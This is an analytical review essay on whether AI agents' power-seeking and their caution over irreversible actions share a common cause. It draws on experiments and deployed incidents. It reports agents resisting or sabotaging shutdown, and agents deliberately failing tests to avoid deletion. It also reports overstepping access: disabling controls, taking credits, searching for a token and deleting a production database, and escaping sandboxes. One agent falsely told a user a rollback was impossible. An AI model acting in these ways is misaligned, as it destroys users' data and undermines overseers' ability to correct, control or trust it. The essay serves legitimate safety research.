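Developers can train an agent to avoid a particular danger. OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place.

Such lessons do not always carry over to new tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes fine-tuning small models, such as Qwen3-4B, on a simulated office with 18 tools. The models learned to ask for confirmation before destructive actions, but lost much of this habit in an online shop with unfamiliar tools because they had associated it with the names of the office tools. Adding each tool's effect to its description helped only a little. This is roughly what one would expect from learned prudence alone, though larger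 models may generalise better.

The training method may also matter. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies examples, with reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards and penalties. Supervised fine-tuning made models rely on tool names, while reinforcement learning made them focus more on what each tool did.

But reinforcement learning can also make agents less careful. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) created tasks with a small chance of a hidden hazard. Checking for it slightly lowers the reward in every run, while acting without checking usually works but sometimes causes serious harm. They trained agents with GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They then tried a new method, TAP, which gives the worst attempts much more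 weight.

The table shows how often agents caused harm when the hazard was present.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | After GRPO | After TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4% | 86.1% | 27.9% |

GRPO made the agents more reckless because acting directly earned more reward on average, even after counting the disasters. Multiplying the penalties by four or eight did not solve the problem. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, so beyond a certain size a larger penalty hardly changes what the agent learns.

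TAP gives each attempt a weight proportional to e^(−2z), where z is how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. If one of eight attempts ends in disaster and the other seven earn equal rewards, the disaster receives about 98 percent of the weight. Simply telling Qwen3-8B to be cautious did much less. It reduced harm on SafeTask from 91.6 to 85.5 percent but increased it on CAPE-Bench from 31.2 to 35.5 percent.

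These results also suggest that an agent might understand exactly what an action could destroy and still go ahead, because its training taught it that the risk was worth taking. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that the pressure to take such risks is widespread. Many benchmarks give an agent that correctly guesses a missing detail as much credit as one that checks, and may give no credit to an agent that stops to ask.

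*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that further training can change a model's attitude to risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, closely reproduced them on choices it had not seen before. Neither result shows whether the new attitude would extend to an unfamiliar kind of loss, such as an option that disappears when an agent reads a record.

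### A test that could separate the accounts

A mixture of the two accounts fits the evidence best. Learned habits and cues seem to determine when a model stops to consider a danger, and stronger models can then work out which options could be lost. Most of the earlier agents seem to have relied more on the cues.

The main doubt about this interpretation is whether Zhang's reminders prompted the models to calculate or made reading the records seem dangerous. The models still read useful records, which supports the first explanation. A further test could replace the reminder with an equally alarming but irrelevant note, such as a warning that the records contain sensitive information. If that note also stopped the models from reading traps, the reminder's content would matter less than its tone.

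A more decisive test would separate how dangerous an action looks from whether anyone can undo it. Researchers could invent tools with unfamiliar names and make four versions of each, varying whether it looks dangerous and whether its effects can be undone. The agent would have to work out from other records whether it could undo the action. An agent that computed option value would hold back from both irreversible versions, while one with learned prudence would hold back from both dangerous-looking versions.

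The reversible versions would have to be truly reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state is fully recorded, the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Existing labels may be unreliable, since the built-in hints for 118 of 481 tools did not match the paper's own draft ratings of reversibility. Researchers would therefore need to test each restoration themselves.

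Researchers could vary how much the lost option is worth. Suppose asking the user lowers the agent's score by 1 point, and each later task that needs a deleted file lowers it by 20. If there is one later task with a 2 percent chance of needing the file, the expected loss is 0.4 points, so the agent should delete the file without asking. If there are five such tasks, the expected loss is 2 points, so it should ask. If an agent became more careful as the number of later tasks grew, while its tools and warnings stayed the same, it would be responding to the option's value.

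Researchers could test more directly whether models learn caution from their training text by training two models that differ only in whether that text includes examples of people checking before they delete things. They could then compare the two models on familiar and unfamiliar losses. The fine-tuning studies cannot settle the question because they start with models that have probably already been trained on many such examples.

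The same tools could test the removal claim. Researchers could train an agent to ignore all later tasks and then see whether it still asked before taking an irreversible action. They would also need to check whether the training had reduced the agent's tendency to preserve itself or acquire resources, to know whether it had curbed power-seeking.

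## Language-model agents offered survival, resources or control

In the tests of irreversible acts, agents had nothing to gain for themselves. Other experiments give language-model agents an opportunity to acquire resources, loosen controls or keep running. The common-cause claim predicts that the agents that most readily take these opportunities will also be the most careful with things that can't be restored.

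### Shortcuts that bring resources or control

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven workplace tasks on simulated computers. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that written policy normally forbade.

| Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| Get an audit report to pass | Use tokens from a restricted reserve |
| Stop a budget shortfall from slowing cloud services | Take credits from another team |
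| Submit a training job before a deadline | Use an account with more privileges |
| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a training run before cost controls end it | Disable the shutdown controls |
| Submit analyses before the agent's virtual machine closes | Tamper with the machine's shutdown |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Leave hidden notes for future sessions |

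Each model did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 percent, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The budget, rollout and analysis tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
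| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Same, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 37 |

When the policy permitted the shortcut, agents took it 17 times if it helped with the task and only once if it did not. An agent that sought resources or control for possible future tasks would have taken it in both cases. But these agents had little reason to keep options open, because the tasks were short and only the one about support tickets involved a future session.

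Most agents that took the shortcut had tried the approved procedure first, and most had opened the relevant policy. When the procedure for the budget task was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a follow-up, Gemini 3 Flash switched on a maintenance override, completed the rollout and switched the override off again. Some agents seem to have treated the chance to fix things later as permission to go ahead. That would fit an agent that cares about irreversibility. But nothing in these tasks had irreversible consequences outside the simulation, so the benchmark cannot show whether the same agents would have stopped if the loss had been permanent.

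The follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, again with the approved procedure blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder to report obstacles, a clear statement of the rule in the prompt, and an official way to record the obstacle. Since such small changes worked, much of the behaviour probably came from how the models weighed finishing the task against following the rules.

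### Killing for energy and refusing to enter poison

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight older models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents compete for food. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and an agent that ran out died. Masumori and Ikegami told the agents they could share energy or kill others to take theirs, but gave them no goal.

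In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In some trials, the agent was also told, in one added sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, an agent was told to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that it would die soon after entering it.

| Model | Attacks | Attacks when told it is a game | Refuses the poison route |
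|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o usually refused to enter the poison, even though it was told to, and usually killed its neighbour. A wish to survive could explain both choices. The refusal resembles caution because it avoids an irreversible act, but it protects only the agent itself, and killing the neighbour is just as irreversible.

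Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the poison as often as GPT-4o but never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. Attacking and refusing were almost uncorrelated across the eight models. Some refusals may not reflect a survival drive. GPT-4o-mini failed to follow the instruction half the time even when the route was safe, and an agent might refuse because it predicts that it will die before it reaches the treasure.

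The samples are also very small. Masumori and Ikegami do not state how many trials they ran, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per condition. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five trials to one when it was told about the game, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The paper's text contradicts its table about which wording stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash from attacking. Because GPT-4o's attacks became rarer in a game, Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the attacks reflect a genuine survival instinct, but the model may equally have been acting out whichever story the prompt suggested.

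### Whether choices about shutdown are consistent

An agent that values its future options should give up more to protect them as the threat grows. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested this with a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brings a penalty, set at a level from 0 to 10. The penalty is a period of shutdown, a period of human oversight, a chance of deletion, reduced computing power or restricted capabilities. A sixth version instead offers free time for picking 2. Eight models played each version 50 times at every level.

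Only five of the 48 combinations of model and version met the standard for a coherent trade-off, a large change that was either gradual or happened at one clear threshold. Three of the five concerned deletion, and none concerned shutdown or oversight. The standard was strict, and many of the models did respond to the threats, but not steadily. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices, for example, swung completely between some levels of shutdown and others, but this counted as a weak trade-off because the pattern was uneven.

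In this game, shutdown was temporary and deletion was permanent. Claude Opus 4.1 ignored shutdowns of any length but gave up the extra point if there was any chance of deletion, as an agent concerned about irreversible losses would. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually gave up the point to avoid even the shortest shutdown.

Mikaelson and colleagues also told the models that they were playing the final round. This is close to the change in time horizon that would test the common-cause claim, because it makes the option to earn points later worthless. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed its choices, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less willing to take the three points. GPT-5's reaction to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, but the estimated effect shrank only from 0.20 to 0.16, and this test used ten samples per level instead of 50. The models' aversion to shutdown and deletion therefore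 does not seem to come mainly from wanting to score later in the game. They may have been protecting something outside the game, or repeating what their training had taught them about such threats.

### A motive or unclear instructions

The best-known evidence of shutdown resistance comes from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen models worked on a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task.

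Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment and found that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that accepting shutdown took priority. Palisade's earlier post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, reported that a similar clarification reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but often did not end it.

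In the online discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one reader argued that "ambiguity" was not the best explanation. The reader suggested that the model might recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but not find this reason strong enough to override an explicit order. According to the reply, an agent might resist shutdown because it would stop the agent from finishing its present task, or because training had given the agent a general tendency to preserve itself, and the experiment gave little evidence of the general tendency.

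The distinction matters for the common-cause claim, because only the general tendency could extend to a vase that the present task does not need.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) removed the ambiguity about whether a shutdown request is genuine. They inserted requests into recordings of agents at work and let each model check the request's digital signature. They also ran tests without signatures and planted fake requests in files that the agents read. The table shows results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

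| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

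Much of the apparent resistance seems to have been suspicion that requests to stop were fake. Without signatures, Qwen and Fable 5, the two models that obeyed fake requests least often, also ignored many genuine ones. With signatures available, Fable 5 always stopped when the request was genuine.

Ambiguity about the sender does not explain every failure to stop. In recordings of real developers' sessions, models failed to stop in only 1.4 percent of tests, but 61 percent of those failures came after the check had confirmed the request. Many of these agents gave unfinished work as their reason. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed one request and then postponed shutdown because it had not submitted a completed fix.

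Other experiments suggest that some models also act in their own interest. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or report its own error. The 15 models tried to prevent, delay or reverse an unwelcome outcome in 26.4 percent of episodes, ranging from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one scenario, agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 percent of episodes when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, compared with 5 percent when the score had no consequences.

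In a core set of scenarios, agents resisted and cited their own fate in 10 percent of episodes, and resisted and cited the task in 12 percent. When the agent faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, resistance citing its fate fell to 3 percent, while resistance citing the task stayed the same. When someone else could reliably do the work, resistance citing the task fell to about 6 percent, while resistance citing the agent's fate stayed the same. Stated reasons can be misleading, but this pattern suggests that resistance has at least two causes, and a general incentive to keep options open may explain neither.

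*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) offers further evidence of a self-preservation motive. Each model judged the same software upgrade twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement. Biased models invented switching costs when they were to be replaced and dismissed the same costs when they were to take over. Unclear instructions about shutdown cannot explain this difference, although assigning the roles may itself have encouraged partiality. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judged the evidence for self-preservation in two earlier studies weak because it could not distinguish a motive from a response to the scenarios' design.

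### Changing one behaviour and watching the rest

Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tried to make a very small model resist shutdown less without changing its other answers. The method altered the model's internal activity without retraining it. The model answered questions about whether to accept a shutdown or leave a process running.

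A detector first checked whether a question was about shutdown. If it was, and the model's answer favored leaving the process running, the method pushed the model's activity in a fixed direction. It tried up to five strengths and kept the weakest one that changed the answer to "stop" without making the model much less likely to give a valid answer. This changed four of the 123 eligible answers, all about the model's own shutdown. None of the 272 answers to control questions changed.

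The detector accounts for most of this apparent separation. It flagged only 12 of the 136 control scenarios, so the method never tried to push the model's answers to the other 124. The study also did not measure whether the model was careful about destructive acts. A stronger test would apply the same push to every question, including some about deleting other people's files. Even that would be weak evidence with only four changed answers in such a small model.

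Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, produced larger changes through training. They fine-tuned some models on principles for a "subordinate" agent that accepts human authority, and others on principles for a "virtuous" agent with its own projects and sense of dignity. They let the models discover plans to replace them, reduce their access to tools or require approval for their actions. The subordinate models did less to oppose these plans, but they were also more willing to comply with harmful requests, including requests for help with crime and misinformation.

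This trade-off fits the removal claim, since training that curbed power-seeking also weakened restraint. But the restraint was refusal of harmful requests, and Del Pinal and colleagues did not test irreversible acts. Their explanation is that an agent trained to obey people will also obey people with bad aims. Such an agent might delete a database whenever told to, but the cause would be its obedience, whether or not it had lost any interest in keeping options open.

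### Whether the two behaviours rise and fall together

A search found no study that measures both power-seeking and care over irreversible acts in the same models. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores 13 models on self-preservation, power-seeking and 11 other aspects, but not on care over irreversible acts.

*SurvAIval* includes two scenarios in which a person asks a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. Agents resisted in 10 percent of episodes in the first scenario and 54 percent in the second, where the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Keeping the memory in the second scenario would preserve both the agent and the notes. Zhang and colleagues counted this as self-preservation because the agent could have told the person about the notes instead, but in most of these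 cases the agent was probably protecting the clinic's data.

In another pair, agents protected an ordinary tool from a cost cut 64 percent of the time and themselves 51 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. A reluctance to remove things could therefore produce both behaviours, even if the agents had no interest in keeping their own options open. Researchers at the University of California suggested a similar explanation after finding that models protect other models from shutdown. They thought "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" might be responsible (Fortune, 2026).

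This overlap makes correlations hard to interpret. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the second-highest rate of self-preservation in *SurvAIval*, at 61 percent, but in 43 percent of those cases it handed the decision back to the person. On a test of caution, it might get credit for asking before a permanent deletion.

Some of the same models appear in separate tests of the two behaviours, which allows a rough comparison.

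| Model | Result in a test of holding back | Self-preservation in *SurvAIval* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best of 17 models at knowing when to act and when to refuse or ask | Highest of 15 models |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Never acted without asking after a search reported two matching records | Third lowest |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Never acted without asking after a search reported two matching records | Second lowest |

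Gemini 3.1 Pro fits the prediction that power-seeking and caution go together, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol contradict it. Results from three models on different tests cannot settle whether the prediction is right. A larger sample might also mislead if developers train their models both to accept shutdown and to ask before deleting things. The models with the most of this training would then be both compliant and careful, even if power-seeking and caution would otherwise have come from the same incentive.

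## Records of deployed agents that destroyed data

Controlled tests have rarely measured access-seeking and destructive acts together, but deployed agents sometimes have the chance to do both. In one of the best-documented incidents, an agent looked for access, found it, and immediately used it to delete a company's data.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. The founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

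The agent found that its credentials did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. This required a token, a kind of password that lets a program give commands, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes.

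The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. Nine seconds later, the volume and the live database were gone. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too. The most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to pick up cars, and the firms had no record of who those customers were.

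Railway told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that it had restored the data. It said the agent had used an old route into Railway's system that deleted volumes immediately, while the dashboard and command-line tool delayed deletion. But the agent could not have restored the volume itself, and later called the deletion "the most destructive, irreversible action possible".

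An agent protecting its own options would have had good reason to stop, because deleting the database ruled out any later task that needed it, and a mistake on this scale makes people take an agent's access away. The token resembles the cupboard key in the robot's room, except that this agent used the token once, to delete the database. It seems to have sought the token for a single step in its task, like the gridworld agents that disabled their off switch to reach a goal.

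The deletion may have resulted partly from a false belief, since the agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed only staging would be affected, where a loss usually matters much less. But an agent that weighed the options it could lose would have checked that guess first. If checking lowers its score by 1 and losing the live database lowers it by 10,000, it should check whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above one in 10,000.

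The incident is therefore evidence against the prediction that agents that seek access will also be careful. It does not refute the claim that power-seeking and caution both come from keeping options open, because nothing suggests that this agent had a general incentive to keep its options open.

### Two deletions without a search for access

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze on all changes. The agent ignored the freeze, but it does not seem to have looked for new credentials. Replit's chief executive wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and the company responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones.

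The other deletion happened in February 2026 at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Alexey Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he was using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform relies on a "state file" that lists what already exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform started building everything again.

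Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state file so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the old file and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with it. It then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting resources individually. Grigorev thought that sounded sensible and let it go ahead. But the old file listed the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform, the snapshots that served as backups, and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work.

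| Incident | How the agent could reach the data | Relevant instruction | How the data came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Searched for a token and found one | No destructive git commands unless asked | Railway restored it |
| Replit | Apparently had access already | No changes during the freeze | Lemkin recovered it |
| DataTalks.Club | Received the old state file from the owner | Delete only the duplicates | Amazon's cloud service restored it after 24 hours |

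So an agent can be careless with data whether or not it seeks extra access. The DataTalks.Club agent had earlier shown caution by advising Grigorev to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Keeping projects separate is standard advice, whereas there are few warnings that swapping a state file can change what a familiar command deletes. This fits controlled tests, where agents' caution often depended on familiar cues.

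### Why a confession is weak evidence of motive

When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the principles it had violated. It wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had run a destructive command nobody requested. Crane treats this answer as a formal statement by the agent, but a language model can write a plausible explanation by rereading its instructions and commands, whether or not that explanation describes what produced the action.

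The conflict may also have been less clear before the deletion than the confession makes it look. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Deleting a cloud volume is worse, as the agent acknowledged, but it is not a git command. An agent that followed the wording of its rules more than their purpose might have seen no conflict until someone asked.

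The Replit agent gave an explanation too, saying it had panicked when its queries returned no results. It also falsely told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. An agent's account of its own motives deserves little trust if the agent can be wrong about something its user can check.

Changing an agent's situation and watching what it does is a better test than asking it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They may have thought nothing real was at stake, but that belief does not fully explain Claude Mythos 5's behaviour. When Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the setting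 was real, the model still went ahead, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

Researchers could replay the PocketOS task in the same way. One version would label the volume as holding live data. If the label stopped the deletion, the agent's mistaken guess would be a good explanation for the original deletion. Another version would give the agent a working token from the start. If the agent still searched for more tokens, that would suggest an interest in access beyond the task.

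### What incident records leave out

Public records do not show how often agents destroy data. Chandler cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience of 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which AI systems took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. The rate would be about one in 14,000 if these cases came from ten million sessions, and about one in 14 million if they came from ten billion. The number of reports could also rise just because more people were using agents.

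Even with complete logs, a developer's incident rate depends on which sessions it counts. Anthropic found three of its four security incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts from exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one per 47,000. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found only the same four incidents at that level of severity, or one per 120 million. The first rate is a better guide to what happens when a model has the opportunity, although the search behind it missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident.

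Agents that ask before deleting something rarely make the news, so incident reports cannot show whether agents that seek access are usually careful. If Grigorev had taken the agent's advice and kept the two projects separate, the deletion would probably not have happened, and nobody would have written about the agent's good judgment.

The reports also make it hard to separate an agent's tendencies from its permissions. If its token had been limited to web domains, the PocketOS agent could have made the same decision and destroyed nothing. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude Code users can require it to ask permission for particular actions, but some prefer to let it work on its own to save time. An agent that asks because its software forces it to is not showing caution of its own. After the deletion, Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform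 commands, which made another accident less likely without changing the model.

Short incident summaries can omit the most relevant detail. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* has an AI-generated description that attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task and does not mention the agent's search for a token. A researcher using such entries to compare the two behaviours would record the destruction but miss the overreach.

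### Developers' measurements

Developers can see incidents that are never reported in the news. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour. In three of them Claude got past a technical limit or restriction, and in the fourth it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact, and none of the four categories involved deleting data. An agent can therefore overreach without destroying anything. The reverse happened at DataTalks.Club, where the agent destroyed data without having searched for access.

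Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and carry out sample tasks on random web pages, sent police a made-up tip through a form about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. Like the rule about git commands, they left out the relevant danger, which here was submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam. The model gained no access by sending the tip and could not take it back.

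Anthropic also tests its models for destructive actions before release. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates of 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview. A companion summary, *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives a rate of 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident.

The improvement was smaller in another set of coding tasks, where evaluators wrote part of the model's output in advance. Mythos Preview acted destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 percent for Opus 4.6. That is a drop of roughly half, compared with a tenfold drop in the first test. *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, adds that Mythos Preview's destructive actions were rarer but had more dramatic consequences. If each failure did ten times as much damage, a tenfold drop in failures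 would leave the expected damage about the same.

It is harder to tell whether overreach also fell. Monitoring of Mythos Preview found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its outputs. Anthropic also reports a rate below 0.01 percent for the later Claude Opus 5, comparable to that of Mythos 5. Both figures are upper limits, so the true rate could have risen or fallen between Mythos Preview and Opus 5. Neither can be compared with the 0.8 percent for destructive actions, because that figure comes from tests designed to provoke failures, while the monitoring covered ordinary work in which the model usually had no reason to get round restrictions.

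Later reports do not show steady progress on either behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that reckless and destructive actions were substantially less common than in Opus 4.7. Unnecessary refusals also fell, so the model had not become safer just by doing less. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively, and ranked it slightly behind the older Mythos Preview on overall alignment. In November 2026, Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to break out of its test environment.

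Destructive actions fell from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, which does not support the removal claim. But the fall tests the claim only if training also weakened the incentive to keep options open over the same period, and these measurements do not show whether it did.

Overreach and destruction could also decrease together for another reason. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get round restrictions to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. The PocketOS agent likewise searched for a token and deleted the volume to get past an obstacle in its work. Training a model to stop and report such obstacles could reduce both behaviours, even if keeping options open had never influenced the model's behaviour. To test this, developers could score the same sessions for both behaviours, and compare tasks in which the agent is stuck with tasks in which extra access is available but unnecessary.
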